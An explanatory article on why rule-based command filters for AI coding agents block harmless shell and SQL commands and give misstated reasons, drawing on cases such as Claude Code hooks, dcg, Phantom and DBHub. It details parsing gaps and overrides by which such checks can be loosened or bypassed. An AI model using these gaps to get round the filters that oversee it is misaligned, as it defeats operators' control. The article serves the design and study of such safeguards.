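# False positives and misstated reasons in rule-based command filters for AI agents

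## What a command filter does and how it can be wrong

A command filter is a program that checks an AI agent's commands before they run and allows them, blocks them or asks the operator to decide. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or calling other tools. The operator is the person who supervises the agent and answers its requests for approval. Many filters use rules, each of which pairs a text pattern with a verdict and usually a fixed message. The filter compares the text of every command with these patterns.

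A command's text is a rough guide to what the command does. Suppose a filter's only rule is to block any command containing `rm -rf`. In a Unix shell, `rm` deletes files, `-r` extends the deletion to everything inside a folder, and `-f` skips the confirmation questions. An agent writing a warning for new team members proposes `echo "Never use rm -rf on the server"`. The filter finds `rm -rf` in the text, blocks the command and returns the message "This command would delete files", although `echo` only prints the words that follow it.

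The filter has made two separate mistakes here. The block is a false positive, which occurs when the filter blocks a harmless command or holds it for approval. The message gives a misstated reason, which is a reason that is not true of the command, whether or not the verdict is right.

### From the agent's proposal to the shell

A real script close to this one appears in Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, part of the manual for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A hook is a program that Claude Code starts at a set point in its work, such as the moment before a command runs. The manual follows the command `rm -rf /tmp/build` through five steps:

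1. The agent proposes the command, and Claude Code packs it into a small structured record along with the name of the tool, Bash (a Unix shell).
2. Claude Code checks whether the hook applies to that tool.
3. An optional condition, `Bash(rm *)`, narrows the hook to commands in which some part is a call to `rm`.
4. The script starts, searches the whole command for `rm -rf`, and on a match prints the verdict "deny" with the reason "Destructive command blocked by hook".
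5. Claude Code reads the verdict, cancels the call and passes the reason to the agent. The shell never receives the command.

With the optional condition in place, the filter doesn't block the `echo` warning, because nothing in it calls `rm`. Without the condition, the script runs on every shell command and denies the `echo` as destructive. When the script finds no match, it exits silently and the command goes on to Claude Code's ordinary permission rules, which may still stop it.

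A command filter can also check database queries, since an agent often reaches a database through a shell command. Anthropic gives the example of a helper agent that may only read data. A script searches each of its shell commands for INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, DROP and three other SQL words that change data or tables, ignoring case. If it finds one, it blocks the command and returns "Blocked: Only SELECT queries are allowed", SELECT being the SQL statement that reads data. The query `SELECT * FROM audit_log WHERE action = 'delete'` only reads data, but the script blocks it because it contains the word "delete", and the message implies that it isn't a SELECT query.

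Larger filters add stages to this process. docs.rs' *destructive_command_guard* describes dcg, an open-source filter that Jeffrey Emanuel began as a Python script and that now works with most of the well-known coding agents. dcg extracts the command and strips the path from the program's name, so that `/usr/bin/git` becomes `git`. If the command contains no keyword such as "git" or "rm", dcg allows it immediately. Otherwise, dcg checks the command against 34 safe patterns and allows it if one matches. If none do, it checks 16 destructive patterns and blocks the command if one matches. A command that matches neither list runs.

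The safe list in dcg includes deletions under `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files, so dcg allows `rm -rf /tmp/build`. Anthropic's sample script denies the same command, and both programs are working as intended.

### Lists, patterns and messages

Anthropic describes three lists of permission rules in Claude Code. Allow rules let matching commands run without a prompt, ask rules prompt the operator, and deny rules block the command. Other products have the same three verdicts under other names. They differ more in how they handle a command that matches several rules, which determines how an operator can fix a false positive.

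In Claude Code, deny rules override ask rules, and ask rules override allow rules, however specific the rules are. A company that denies `aws *`, which covers every command to Amazon's cloud service, therefore cannot exempt the harmless `aws s3 ls` by adding an allow rule. OpenAI's *Rules*, the guide to the filter in the coding agent Codex, likewise states that the strictest matching rule applies, and the code editor Zed puts its deny list above its allow list. Google's *Policy engine*, which covers the command-line agent Gemini CLI, instead gives each rule a priority number, so a narrow allow rule with a higher number can override a broad deny rule. dcg checks its safe patterns first. An operator can therefore fix a false positive in Gemini CLI or dcg by adding an exception, but in Claude Code, Codex or Zed has to narrow or remove the rule that caused it.

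A command that matches no rule may still wait for approval. Gemini CLI asks by default before running any shell command. GitHub's Copilot CLI runs read-only commands automatically and requires approval for destructive ones. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the prompt shows the command and the line "This command requires approval". That line is true but gives no reason. The operator can approve once, refuse, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a new allow rule. On some prompts the operator can also switch to an automatic mode. An override is anything an operator does to let a flagged command run. The dcg manual lists four kinds, from bypassing the filter for a single command to deleting its entry from the agent's settings.

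A pattern can be an exact command, or it can use a wildcard or regular expression to cover many commands. The wildcard `*` stands for any text, so `git log *` covers every `git log` command. Spacing matters. Anthropic notes that `ls*` matches the unrelated program `lsof`, but `ls *` does not. A regular expression is a fuller notation for describing sets of strings. JetBrains, which makes the coding agent Junie, gives the example `^\Qgit diff \E\S+$`, which matches "git diff" and a space, followed only by an unbroken run of non-space characters.

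Which part of a command a filter checks also matters. Google's introductory rule denies commands that begin with `rm -rf`, so it would allow the `echo` warning. Codex compares its patterns with the command's list of arguments, starting from the first, so it treats the `echo` warning as a command that starts with `echo`. OpenAI also lets rule writers attach examples of commands that should and should not match, which Codex checks when it loads the file. A writer who thinks of the right example can catch a false positive before it affects an operator.

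People usually write a rule's message along with the rule, before any agent has proposed a command. Who sees the message depends on the tool and the verdict. Claude Code sends the reason for a denial to the agent, shows the reason for an ask verdict in the operator's prompt, and records the reason for an allow verdict only in a debugging log. Gemini CLI returns denial messages to both the model and the user. OpenAI recommends that a blocking rule's message name an alternative where one exists. A misstated reason can therefore mislead an agent planning its next step or an operator deciding whether to approve a command.

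### Four outcomes and two rates

Each check has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the command is dangerous and whether the filter flags it (blocks it or holds it for approval). The counts below are invented for illustration and cover 1,000 commands.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 (true positives) | 49 (false positives) | 65 |
| Allowed | 4 (false negatives) | 931 (true negatives) | 935 |
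| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless commands that the filter flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged commands that are dangerous, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. The same filter can look good on one measure and poor on the other. A developer who tests it on harmless commands sees 95% of them go through, while an operator who sees only the flagged commands finds that about three in four interruptions were unnecessary.

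False negatives, dangerous commands that the filter lets through, are a limit of any filter that works on text. Weighing them against false positives is a matter of judgment, and two passages in the dcg manual do it differently. One treats lost work as worse than a few extra prompts. The other, explaining why dcg lets a command run when its analysis fails, says that "a blocked legitimate command is more disruptive than a missed dangerous one".

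### Three standards for a false positive

The table requires that someone has already classified each command as dangerous or harmless. There are at least three standards for doing this, and they give different results in ordinary cases.

By one standard, a flag is correct if the command is of the kind the rule describes. A rule against `rm -rf` is about running `rm` with those options, so the `echo` warning is a false positive and the flag on `rm -rf dist/` is not.

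A filter's decision to flag a command can also be judged by the command's real effect, which depends on the state of the machine. In a fresh copy of a project that has no `dist` folder yet, `rm -rf dist/` deletes nothing and exits without an error. Flagging it fits the rule's meaning, but the command is harmless.

A filter can also correctly identify a deletion that the operator wants. Build tools put their finished output in a folder such as `dist`, and developers routinely clear it before building again. `rm -rf dist/` matches the rule and does delete files, but most operators would want it to run, since the next build recreates everything in the folder. In the diagram of dcg's design on docs.rs, a user asks the agent to "delete the build artifacts", and the agent runs `rm -rf ./build`. The default rules block recursive deletion outside temporary folders, but the same manual includes an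 exemption for exactly `rm -rf ./build`, with the reason "Build cleanup", so its author evidently expected operators to want this command.

Claude Code's auto mode takes the operator's wishes into account when it checks an action. A language-model monitor, which judges actions in context, does most of the reviewing in place of the operator. According to Anthropic, some of the monitor's rules block an action regardless of what the user wants, while others give way to an explicit request. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. The manual also lists blocked pushes to a company's own repositories among the most common false positives. Such a push does fit the rule when nobody has listed the destination as trusted, so "false" here must mean that the block went against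 what the company wanted. Deny rules and explicit ask rules apply before the monitor reviews an action, and a request in the conversation does not lift them.

Google uses a broader definition for static analysis tools, which inspect source code for bugs without running it. It counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer took no positive action after seeing it. A correct warning with a confusing message can count as one, because developers react to it as they would to a false warning. By this definition, a correct verdict can be an error if the reason given for it is bad.

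The choice of standard changes the filter's measured precision and false positive rate. Suppose the operator had asked for 10 of the 16 true positives in the table as clean-ups. Those 10 become false positives if the standard is what the operator wanted. Precision then falls from about 25% to 9% (6 of 65), and the false positive rate rises from 5% to 6% (59 of 990), even though the filter flagged the same commands.

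### Three claims in a reason

A reason can contain up to three claims: that the command contains certain text, that it would have a certain effect, and that this effect is harmful. For `rm -rf dist/`, the claims might be that the command contains "rm -rf", that it would delete the `dist` folder and its contents, and that losing them would be harmful.

Whether a command matches a pattern depends only on its text. Its effect depends on how the shell reads it and what is on the disk. Whether that effect is harmful depends on backups, whether a rebuild can restore the files, and what the operator asked for. A simple pattern filter checks only for the match, yet its message usually describes the effect or the harm. "Destructive command blocked by hook" describes an effect. "Deletion is permanent", the sample message in Google's guide, suggests harm, but permanently deleting a build folder does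 no harm. A message such as "This command contains the text rm -rf" would always be true, but the operator would have to work out the effect and whether it is harmful.

The dcg program's explain mode separately reports the matched text, the name of the rule, the reason and a longer explanation, so an operator can check the match without relying on the rest. The manual's sample block message has only the reason, the command and a tip.

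A filter's verdict and its stated reason can each be right or wrong independently. The table below covers commands that a filter stopped, and a verdict counts as right if an informed operator would have wanted the command stopped. Two of the examples use git, which stores successive versions of a project as commits. Edits made since the last commit are "uncommitted", and `git reset --hard` discards them and can also move the project back to an earlier commit.

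| | Reason true of the command | Reason not true of the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Right to stop it** | `git reset --hard HEAD` would wipe out a morning's edits that nobody asked the agent to discard. Message: "git reset --hard destroys uncommitted changes". | `git reset --hard HEAD~5`, with no uncommitted edits, would drop five commits that the operator wants to keep. Message: "git reset --hard destroys uncommitted changes". |
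| **Wrong to stop it** | `rm -rf dist/` would clear a build folder, as the operator asked. Message: "Recursive deletion outside temp". | `echo "Never use rm -rf on the server"` would print a sentence. Message: "Destructive command blocked by hook". |

The five-commit case comes from the first example in the dcg manual, but assumes there are no uncommitted edits. The example's tip is to use `git stash`, which sets uncommitted edits aside. In this case it would save nothing, and the reset would still remove the five commits from the branch. Neither the false positive rate nor precision reflects the mistake, because the verdict counts as a true positive. An operator who checks the message and finds no uncommitted edits could reasonably conclude that the block was a false alarm and let the command run.

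## How text matching misreads shell and SQL commands

Before a shell runs anything, it splits the line into commands at marks such as `;`, `|` and `&&`, splits each command into words, uses quotation marks to decide which text belongs together, and replaces variables with their values. It then runs the program named by the first word and passes it the rest as arguments. A database parses a query similarly before it touches any data. A filter that searches the raw text does none of this, so it makes mistakes wherever these steps change what the text means.

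### Text that the shell never runs

Many commands contain text that the shell only passes along, such as the quoted argument in the `echo` warning or a commit message. For example, `git commit -m "Explain why git push --force is forbidden"` creates a commit without pushing anything. Shell comments, which begin with `#`, have no effect, but a pattern can still match them. The longest passages of such text are usually in heredocs, which pass several lines to a program as input, between an opening marker such as `<<EOF` and a closing line `EOF`. Agents often use heredocs to write files.

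Phantom, an open-source AI agent, had this problem in April 2026. Its filter searched the whole command for phrases such as `docker compose down`, which stops and removes a group of containers. On 25 April the filter blocked a journal entry because the text in its heredoc used that phrase to describe an earlier blocked attempt. Two days later, while drafting a bug report (issue 100 in the project's public list), the user who had noticed this tried to save a short script that reproduced the error. The filter blocked the script too, because it contained the same phrase.

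The issue includes a test of four patterns on six commands. The patterns match `docker compose down`, `git push` with `--force` anywhere after it, `git reset --hard`, and `rm -rf /`, which would delete everything on the machine. They blocked one real force-push and three commands that only wrote or printed a sentence mentioning a forbidden command.

On the reporter's commands, the filter had a precision of 25% and a false positive rate of 60%, but the reporter chose those commands to show the bug, so neither figure can be applied to ordinary work. Phantom's existing tests checked that each pattern caught its target and that a few plainly safe commands passed, but they didn't include a harmless command containing a forbidden phrase. The reporter also complained that the blocks pushed the agent to describe forbidden commands vaguely instead of naming them, which made its journal less precise.

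### Four repairs for Phantom

The reporter suggested four repairs. Applying each of them to the six test commands gives these results:

| Command | Original | Tokenise | Remove heredoc bodies | Anchor patterns | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git push --force origin main` | block | block | block | block | ask |
| Heredoc writing "Reminder: git push --force is forbidden" to a file | block | allow | allow | allow | ask |
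| `echo 'CONTRIBUTING says git push --force is forbidden'` | block | allow | block | allow | ask |
| `printf` adding "A session tried docker compose down" to a journal | block | allow | block | allow | ask |
| `echo 'hello world'` | allow | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| `ls -la` | allow | allow | allow | allow | allow |

Tokenising splits the command into words and operators, keeping each quoted argument whole. The filter can then identify `echo` as the program and ignore what it prints. Tokenising also stops a pattern from matching a combination of words from different commands. Phantom's original pattern matches `git push origin main && npm install --force`, where `--force` belongs to the package installer and the push is ordinary.

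The reporter thought this the best long-term fix and estimated that it would take about 30 lines of code or one new library. The filter can still misread commands, though. To recognise a force-push, it has to check that the word after `git` is `push` and that some later word is exactly `--force`. If it instead joins the arguments back into one string and runs the old pattern on that, it will again block the commit message about force-pushes. The table also assumes that the tokeniser recognises heredocs. A tokeniser that doesn't will treat a line of notes as part of the command.

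A smaller fix is to remove heredoc bodies before the search. In the pull request *hooks* (a proposed change to a project's code), truffle-dev added a function that deletes the body and leaves the rest of the command for the patterns to search. Of its four new tests, two contain harmless notes and two contain a real dangerous command outside the heredoc. Without the change, the two tests with harmless notes failed. With it, all 15 tests in the file passed. truffle-dev acknowledges that `echo` and `printf` still cause false blocks, which is why two false blocks remain in the table.

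The function also misses some heredocs. It recognizes one only when the line ends right after the opening marker, as in `cat > note.md <<EOF`. In the equally common `cat <<EOF > note.md`, the file name comes after the marker, so the function leaves the body in place and the filter blocks the same harmless note. All four new tests use the first form.

Not every heredoc is plain data, either. If the opening marker is unquoted, the shell processes certain characters in the body. cc-safety-net, another filter for coding agents, therefore treats such a body as plain text only if it contains no `$`, backtick or backslash, and otherwise searches the raw text. A note that mentions a forbidden command and a price of $20 would be searched because of the dollar sign.

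An anchored pattern matches only at the start of the command or just after `;`, `|` or `&`, where a new command could begin. In the table it does as well as tokenising, but that result depends on the wording of the test sentences. The anchored pattern blocks `echo 'Ask first; git push --force is forbidden'` because the forbidden phrase follows a semicolon, even though that semicolon is inside quotes. It also blocks a heredoc containing a table row such as `| git push --force | forbidden |`. The reporter also expected problems with text in which a line begins with the forbidden phrase.

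Asking the operator instead of blocking doesn't correct any of the matches. The three harmless commands run after the operator approves them, but they are still false positives because the filter held them. The reporter considered asking only a fallback, since it gives up a guard that works silently.

### Words with more than one meaning

The crudest filters match strings of letters even inside longer words. *Safe-mode shell blocklist scans the entire command text* (CoreRasurae, August 2026) describes a filter in the agent framework cleveractors that refuses any command containing `rm`, `del`, `format`, `shutdown`, `reboot` or `kill`. When an agent used heredocs to write a calculator program in Python, the filter refused every attempt to write two of the files because they contained the word "deliberately" and the name `format_value`. "Confirm" and "perform" both contain `rm`, and "skillful"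 contains `kill`. The framework's specification required this behavior, so CoreRasurae proposed revising the specification first.

A regular expression can require a word boundary, written `\b`, so that `\bdel\b` doesn't match "deliberately". A short SQL filter by Ayi456 has a boundary only at the end of its keywords, which include "set" and "do". It blocks `SELECT title FROM todo LIMIT 10 OFFSET 20`, a query for ten items from a to-do list, because "todo" ends in "do" and "OFFSET" ends in "set". Boundaries on both sides would let this query through, but they wouldn't help the calculator if it calls Python's `format()` function, because `format` is a whole word there.

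Many SQL keywords have a second, harmless use. In MySQL, the statement `REPLACE INTO users ...` changes a table, while the function `REPLACE(product_name, 'Old', 'New')` changes text only in query results. An Amazon Web Services server that gives agents access to MySQL listed REPLACE among the words that modify data. shahar-shabtay-ni reported in *REPLACE() string function blocked as mutating operation in SELECT queries* that the server refused every SELECT query that used the function. The suggested fix was to look for `REPLACE INTO` instead.

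A series of changes to DBHub shows that that repair is less safe than it looks. DBHub, from the company Bytebase, lets agents query several kinds of database. Its read-only mode originally checked only the first keyword of a query. In *Fix*, DBHub's pull request 292, tianzhou (2026) extended the check to the rest of the statement. The code first removes comments and quoted strings, so searching a log for the value `'delete'` doesn't trigger the check. Words outside quotation marks still caused problems, and tianzhou revised the patterns several times in one day.

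| Version of the check | `REPLACE()` function | Subquery named `replace` (MySQL) | `SHOW CREATE TABLE` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any listed keyword, anywhere | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| REPLACE only if no "(" follows | allow | refuse | refuse |
| Same pattern, but only in queries that begin with WITH | allow | refuse | allow |
| Only `REPLACE INTO` | allow | allow | allow |
| REPLACE only if no "(" follows, restored | allow | refuse | allow |

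`SHOW CREATE TABLE` only displays a table's definition, but a keyword search can mistake it for a command that creates something because it contains the word CREATE. Limiting the search to queries that begin with WITH, which introduces a named subquery, solved that problem. The search still flagged queries such as `WITH replace AS (SELECT 1) SELECT * FROM replace`, where `replace` is only the subquery's name. To fix this, tianzhou first dropped the REPLACE check for databases where REPLACE is only a function, then narrowed it to `REPLACE INTO` for the others.

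By then the table had no false positives left. But GitHub's Copilot, which reviewed the change automatically, pointed out that INTO is optional in MySQL, so `REPLACE tbl_name SET ...` also changes data. tianzhou went back to the broader pattern and accepted the false positive on names as "a security tradeoff". REPLACE is a reserved word in MySQL and MariaDB, so few people would use it as a name there. The narrow pattern would have spared them a false positive but missed some statements that change data.

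The final version has another false positive, which the discussion doesn't mention. Its keyword list includes TRUNCATE, a statement that empties a table, but MySQL also has a `TRUNCATE()` function that shortens a number. The filter would refuse the query `WITH p AS (SELECT 19.987 AS price) SELECT TRUNCATE(price, 2) FROM p`, which only returns 19.98, because the exception for an opening bracket applies only to REPLACE.

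DBHub never merged pull request 292, which tianzhou closed on 28 March 2026. In May, another proposed change, *Fix* (calghar, 2026), described the existing code as already blocking INSERT, DELETE and DROP, so a similar check did reach the program. calghar lists the problem with WITH queries under number 275 instead of 292 and doesn't give the pattern for REPLACE, so it is unclear whether DBHub's users got the broad version or the narrow one.

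calghar's own change repeated the mistake with a different word. It blocked the MySQL function `load_file`, which reads a file on the server, by searching for the name on its own, and so would have refused a query that used a column called `load_file`. After a review calghar added the requirement that an opening bracket follow.

### When the filter and the shell parse differently

To tell commands from data, a filter needs a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of text. The shell or database has its own parser, which sometimes interprets the same text differently.

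The code editor Cursor prompted a user for permission to run `n`, a command that didn't exist. The user was working in PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, which writes a line break inside text as a backtick followed by the letter n. A reply in *Command allowlist prompting for strange commands* explained that Cursor's parser didn't handle this notation, so it took the n for a separate command.

A parser can also support only part of a shell's grammar and refuse the rest. A test in *fix(exec): allow heredoc operator (<<) in allowlist security mode* gives an agent's command checker two `echo` commands on separate lines. The checker is supposed to refuse them with the reason "unsupported shell token" followed by the line break. Any shell accepts these commands, which just print two lines of text. The refusal is therefore a false positive, although the stated reason describes a limit of the checker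 rather than a fault in the command.

Quotation marks can trigger false warnings even in simple commands. AndersHeie reported that after an update, Claude Code asked for confirmation of ordinary commands such as `git commit -m "message"`, with the warning "Command contains quoted characters in flag names". In this example, the flag (option) name is `-m`, and the quotation marks are around its value. Allow rules that had covered these commands no longer prevented the prompt, which interrupted automated multi-agent work.

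In SQL, a semicolon ends a statement, and some filters allow only one statement at a time. Ayi456's filter counts statements by splitting the text at every semicolon, including those inside quoted strings. It therefore rejects `SELECT id FROM notes WHERE body = 'first; second'` as two statements, although a database would read the semicolon as part of the quoted value.

These errors are older than AI agents. MySQL's driver for Java programs used to protect some read-only connections by checking whether a statement began with the letter S, for SELECT. Giacoppo (2021), in *Incorrectly identified WITH...SELECT as unsafe for read-only connections*, pointed out that this check blocked harmless queries beginning with WITH. MySQL's developers agreed, and a later version checked keywords and their context, and allowed statements it couldn't classify.

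### Effects that depend on the state of the machine

Even a correct parse of a command may not show what the command will do. `git reset --hard`, with no commit named, discards any uncommitted edits, but it changes nothing in a repository that has none. The text is identical in both cases, so a rule that forbids the command blocks both. In the second case, the usual message about destroying uncommitted changes is also false.

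A filter could avoid this by first running `git status`, which lists uncommitted edits. It would have to do so in the folder where the reset will run, which isn't always where the agent started. For example, `cd ../website && git reset --hard` resets a different project. The result can also go out of date if the operator saves a file in an editor between the check and the reset.

Shell variables cause a similar problem. `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"` may delete a temporary folder that the last build created, but the path is stored in the shell, outside the command's text. A filter that exempts deletions under `/tmp` can't apply the exemption without the variable's value. If it blocks every command whose path is unknown, it will stop many harmless ones.

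Apache Magpie, an open-source framework for maintaining software projects, has rules that depend on information outside the command text. One stops an agent from labelling a pull request "ready for maintainer review" while automated checks on it are still waiting for someone to approve them. The labelling command is the same whether or not any checks are waiting, so the filter has to look up their status. Another rule limits comments that notify other people, but exempts an operator commenting on their own pull request. To apply that exemption, the filter has to look up who opened the request and who is logged in.

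The effect of a database statement can depend on an earlier one. PostgreSQL lets a user prepare a named statement and run it later, so `EXECUTE monthly_report` may read sales figures or change them, depending on which statement was prepared under that name. The data-exploration tool Apache Superset uses a parser that does not analyse several PostgreSQL statements of this kind. sha174n proposed that Superset's read-only mode count EXECUTE, CALL and COPY as writes. This cautious rule would also refuse `COPY sales TO STDOUT`, which only exports a table.

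### Keyword search, tokenising and full parsing

The methods differ in how much of the command's structure they recover. A keyword search recovers none, while a tokeniser finds the words and operators. A full parser builds a syntax tree, which records which word names a program, which words are arguments, where a heredoc begins and ends, and whether `REPLACE` is a function or a statement. Filters of all three kinds also let some dangerous commands through. The table compares how they treat five harmless commands, assuming that each filter has a rule against the relevant dangerous command.

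| Harmless command | Keyword search | Tokeniser | Full parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git commit -m "Explain why git push --force is forbidden"` | flags | allows | allows |
| Heredoc with the same sentence | flags | depends on its support for heredocs | allows |
| `SELECT REPLACE(name, 'Old', 'New') FROM products` | flags | allows only if the rule checks for "(" | allows |
| `git reset --hard` in a clean repository | flags | flags | flags |
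| `rm -rf dist/`, at the operator's request | flags | flags | flags |

How much a tokeniser helps depends on which parts of its output the filter keeps. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* splits a pipeline into commands and takes the first word of each, ignoring shell keywords such as `if` and `for`. A rule based on these names can tell `echo` from `git`, but it has to treat `git status`, which only reports, the same as `git push`.

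A rule can be more specific when it uses a syntax tree. The filter in *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to distinguish reading a sensitive file from writing to it, so it doesn't block `cat /etc/os-release`, which displays the system's version, just because the file is in `/etc`. The dcg filter parses heredocs in the language they contain. According to docs.rs, it first searches for signs of a heredoc or an embedded script, which takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, and parses the contents only if it finds any. Parsing takes up to five milliseconds, so speed is a weak argument for relying on keywords alone.

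No parser handles every input, so a filter's designer has to decide what happens to commands it can't parse. MemberJunction's *assertReadOnlyNativeQuery*, which checks stored database queries, rejects any query it can't parse because it can't prove the query is read-only. Every read-only query that the parser can't handle is therefore a false positive. Liu and colleagues' filter blocks an unparseable command only if it also contains words associated with danger. By default, dcg allows such a command unless it contains one of a short list of phrases, including `git reset --hard`. Both of these filters fall back on keyword matching, so a harmless note that confuses the parser can still be blocked for the words it contains.

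A checker can parse the shell's grammar and still lack information about what each program does with its arguments. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested a checker that detects invalid commands, which is simpler than detecting dangerous ones. The shell's syntax check rejected none of the 1,986 valid commands, but the full checker, which also compared each command's options with the program's help text, rejected 198 of them (10%). All of those errors came from the options check, because help texts are incomplete and hard for a program to parse.

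A filter for dangerous commands must take into account what an option does as well as whether it exists. `git push --force-with-lease` overwrites a shared branch only if nobody else has changed it since the agent last fetched it. Phantom's force-push pattern matches this command because the text contains `--force`. A parser would distinguish the two options, but someone still has to decide how the rule should treat each of them. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) found that five coding agents built on the same family of parsers held between 1.9% and 23.0% of 161 harmless read-only commands for approval, so the choice of parser can't account for most of the difference.

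A database's own parser is correct by definition, but the database can still block harmless requests. Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* describes a mode in which the database itself prevents changes. Besides statements that write data, this mode blocks any function labeled both as possibly having side effects and as either compiled into the database or written in C. Some of these functions can do things that the database's usual safeguard against writes wouldn't catch, such as ending another user's connection. The database identifies exactly which function a query calls, but the block depends only on the labels, so harmless functions are blocked along with harmful ones.

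## How a filter comes to give the wrong reason

A rule's author usually writes its message with one kind of command in mind, but the filter prints that message for every command that matches the rule, including commands the author never thought of.

kenryu (2026), in *CC Safety Net*, describes how users can add rules to the filter of that name. Each rule must have a reason of up to 256 characters, which the filter shows when it blocks a command. Suppose a team wants its agents to use only the standard build file when they run `make`, a build tool. It blocks the option `-f`, which selects a different file, and gives the reason "Use the project's own build file". An agent then runs `make -Cfrontend`, which builds the part of the project in the folder `frontend`. CC Safety Net reads the letters after a single hyphen as separate options, so it finds an `f` and blocks the command with a message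 about build files. kenryu lists this way of reading options as a known limitation.

Each rule also needs at least one test command that it should block, and kenryu recommends adding similar but safe commands that it should allow. The tests check whether the filter blocks a command and which rule blocks it, but not the reason given. A rule can therefore pass all its tests and still print a message that is wrong for some of the commands it blocks.

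Error messages from other software have the same problem. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) examined 3,001 messages from 150 servers that give agents access to outside tools. Of these, 949 included advice on what the caller should do next. In 477 of those, whether the advice was right depended on things the server couldn't observe, such as the caller's tools or permissions.

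### A search term reported as a write operation

The Python library ractogateway has a guard that checks SQL queries written by a language model. In read-only mode, it searches each query for the pattern `\b(INSERT|UPDATE|DELETE|...|UPSERT)\b`, ignoring case. Suppose an agent wants to know who deleted some records and writes `SELECT * FROM audit_log WHERE action = 'DELETE'`. The pattern matches the search term because the point between a letter and a quotation mark counts as a word boundary. The guard then inserts the matched word into a fixed message and returns "Generated SQL contains a disallowed write operation: 'DELETE'", adding that only SELECT queries are permitted.

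The query is a SELECT query with no write operation. The guard checks only for disallowed keywords, so the function's documentation is more accurate than the error message when it describes the error as a response to "a disallowed keyword". The message refers to a "write operation" instead, which is a claim about what the query would do.

The guard also reports only the first match. Given `SELECT REPLACE(name, '-', ' ') FROM customers; DELETE FROM customers`, it reports REPLACE as the write operation. REPLACE is the harmless text function here, but the DELETE would empty the customer table. The guard is right to block the command but gives the wrong reason. An operator who recognises the function could dismiss the block as a false alarm without noticing the DELETE.

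Other filters also stop early, since one match is enough to decide the verdict. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a system of agents that improve programs. The system's permission check stops at the first rule that denies a call and returns that rule's reason to the agent, so the agent learns of a second objection only after dealing with the first.

A filter's reason can also be true of only part of what it blocked. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, counted 64 denials over seven weeks of work on a physics program, where a deny list kept a coding agent away from protected files. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands on one line and only one contained a forbidden term, but the filter refused the whole line. The reason it gave was true of one command at best, and the agent had to work out which. The figures come from one researcher's project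 and count each denied retry separately.

### Quotation marks in the wrong place

A reader has to know some SQL to see that RactoGateway's reason is false, but anyone can check the warning in Claude Code issue 27957 against the command. In that issue, *Add option to disable 'Command contains quoted characters in flag names' warning*, AndersHeie (February 2026) reported the warning for commands that had quotation marks only around a flag's value.

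The issue doesn't include Claude Code's source, so the cause is uncertain. The check may have wrongly treated values as names. Or it may have been meant to cover values, and its message described only part of what it covered.

Narrow allow rules didn't prevent the mistaken warning about quotation marks in a commit message. According to the issue, the only workaround was to add `Bash(*)`, which lets every shell command run without a prompt unless another rule stops it. AndersHeie pointed out that this defeats the purpose of narrow rules.

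The issue was a request for any of three changes: a setting to disable the check, an exemption for commands that match an allow rule, or documentation of exactly what triggers the warning. Users wanted the documentation so they could reword their commands. The existing message couldn't help with that because it directed them to quotation marks that weren't there.

### One message for several checks

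Some filters run several checks and give the same reason whichever one fails. *Project Bugs*, a software project's list of repaired errors, has an example from December 2024. The project's tool for running an agent's commands refused this one:

`Select-String -Pattern "667eea|764ba2" -Path "src\components\*.css"`

The command searches a website's style files for either of two colour codes. The tool reported "unsafe patterns (chaining or subshells)", but the command doesn't run several commands from one line (chaining) or run commands in a separate shell process inside another (a subshell).

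According to the project's note, the cause was a check for parentheses that ignored quotation marks, but the command contains no parentheses. It does contain a `|`, which connects two commands when it is outside quotation marks but here means "or". The check for chaining operators is therefore the more likely cause.

As a result, the repair may have missed the problem. According to the note, the new code first looks for chaining operators, including `|`, then removes quoted text and looks for parentheses. If the first search still covers quoted text, the tool will still refuse the same command. The note marks the bug as fixed but includes no test result, only advice to try the command after a restart. A message that named the offending character would have shown the developer which check to repair.

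*RuntimeTickets* (2026) deals with the same ambiguity in a gate that restricts what an agent's add-on skills may do. The gate records the same reason whether the program hosting the agent never granted a permission or a narrower permit for the task left it out. The researchers therefore determined the cause of each refusal from the permissions instead of the recorded reason. Of 1,473 refused requests, 798 fell outside what the host had granted, and the permit's rules blocked the other 675. An operator would have to change a different setting to lift each kind of refusal.

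### Blocks caused by the filter itself

When a filter fails to parse a command, its message may describe the failure as a fault in the command. *Claude Code Worktree Says Command Is Too Complex?*, by the software vendor Aident, collects user reports of this from sessions in a worktree, a second working copy of a project. On 5 August 2026 a user reported that Claude Code had refused `echo "$TERM"` as too complex. The command only prints the terminal type. The refusal probably came from a limit in how the checker handles variables, but Anthropic hadn't confirmed a cause.

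A filter that misreads a command can mislead people even when it states no reason. In *Allow List fails to auto-approve commands with complex quoted arguments (PowerShell)*, a user of a Google coding tool complained that it asked for approval of commands already on the allow list when their arguments contained characters such as backslashes or parentheses inside quotation marks. The user suspected that the tool split these arguments incorrectly and so failed to recognise the command. Anyone who saw the approval prompt could reasonably assume that the command wasn't on the list.

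Some blocks have nothing to do with the command. kenryu warns that after an upgrade, CC Safety Net blocks commands if it finds custom rules in its old configuration files, until the user converts them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code has a setting that makes it treat a crashed hook as a denial. On some Windows machines, this can happen even without the setting. An operator who sees only that a safety hook blocked the command would naturally conclude that the hook found something dangerous.

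*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) counted such faults separately. It tested a guard that checks the actions of customer-service agents against written policies. The guard blocked 1,702 calls, of which 1,613 broke a policy and 17 had malformed arguments. The other 72, or about 4%, were blocked because of faults in the component that gathers facts for the guard.

### What bug reports can show

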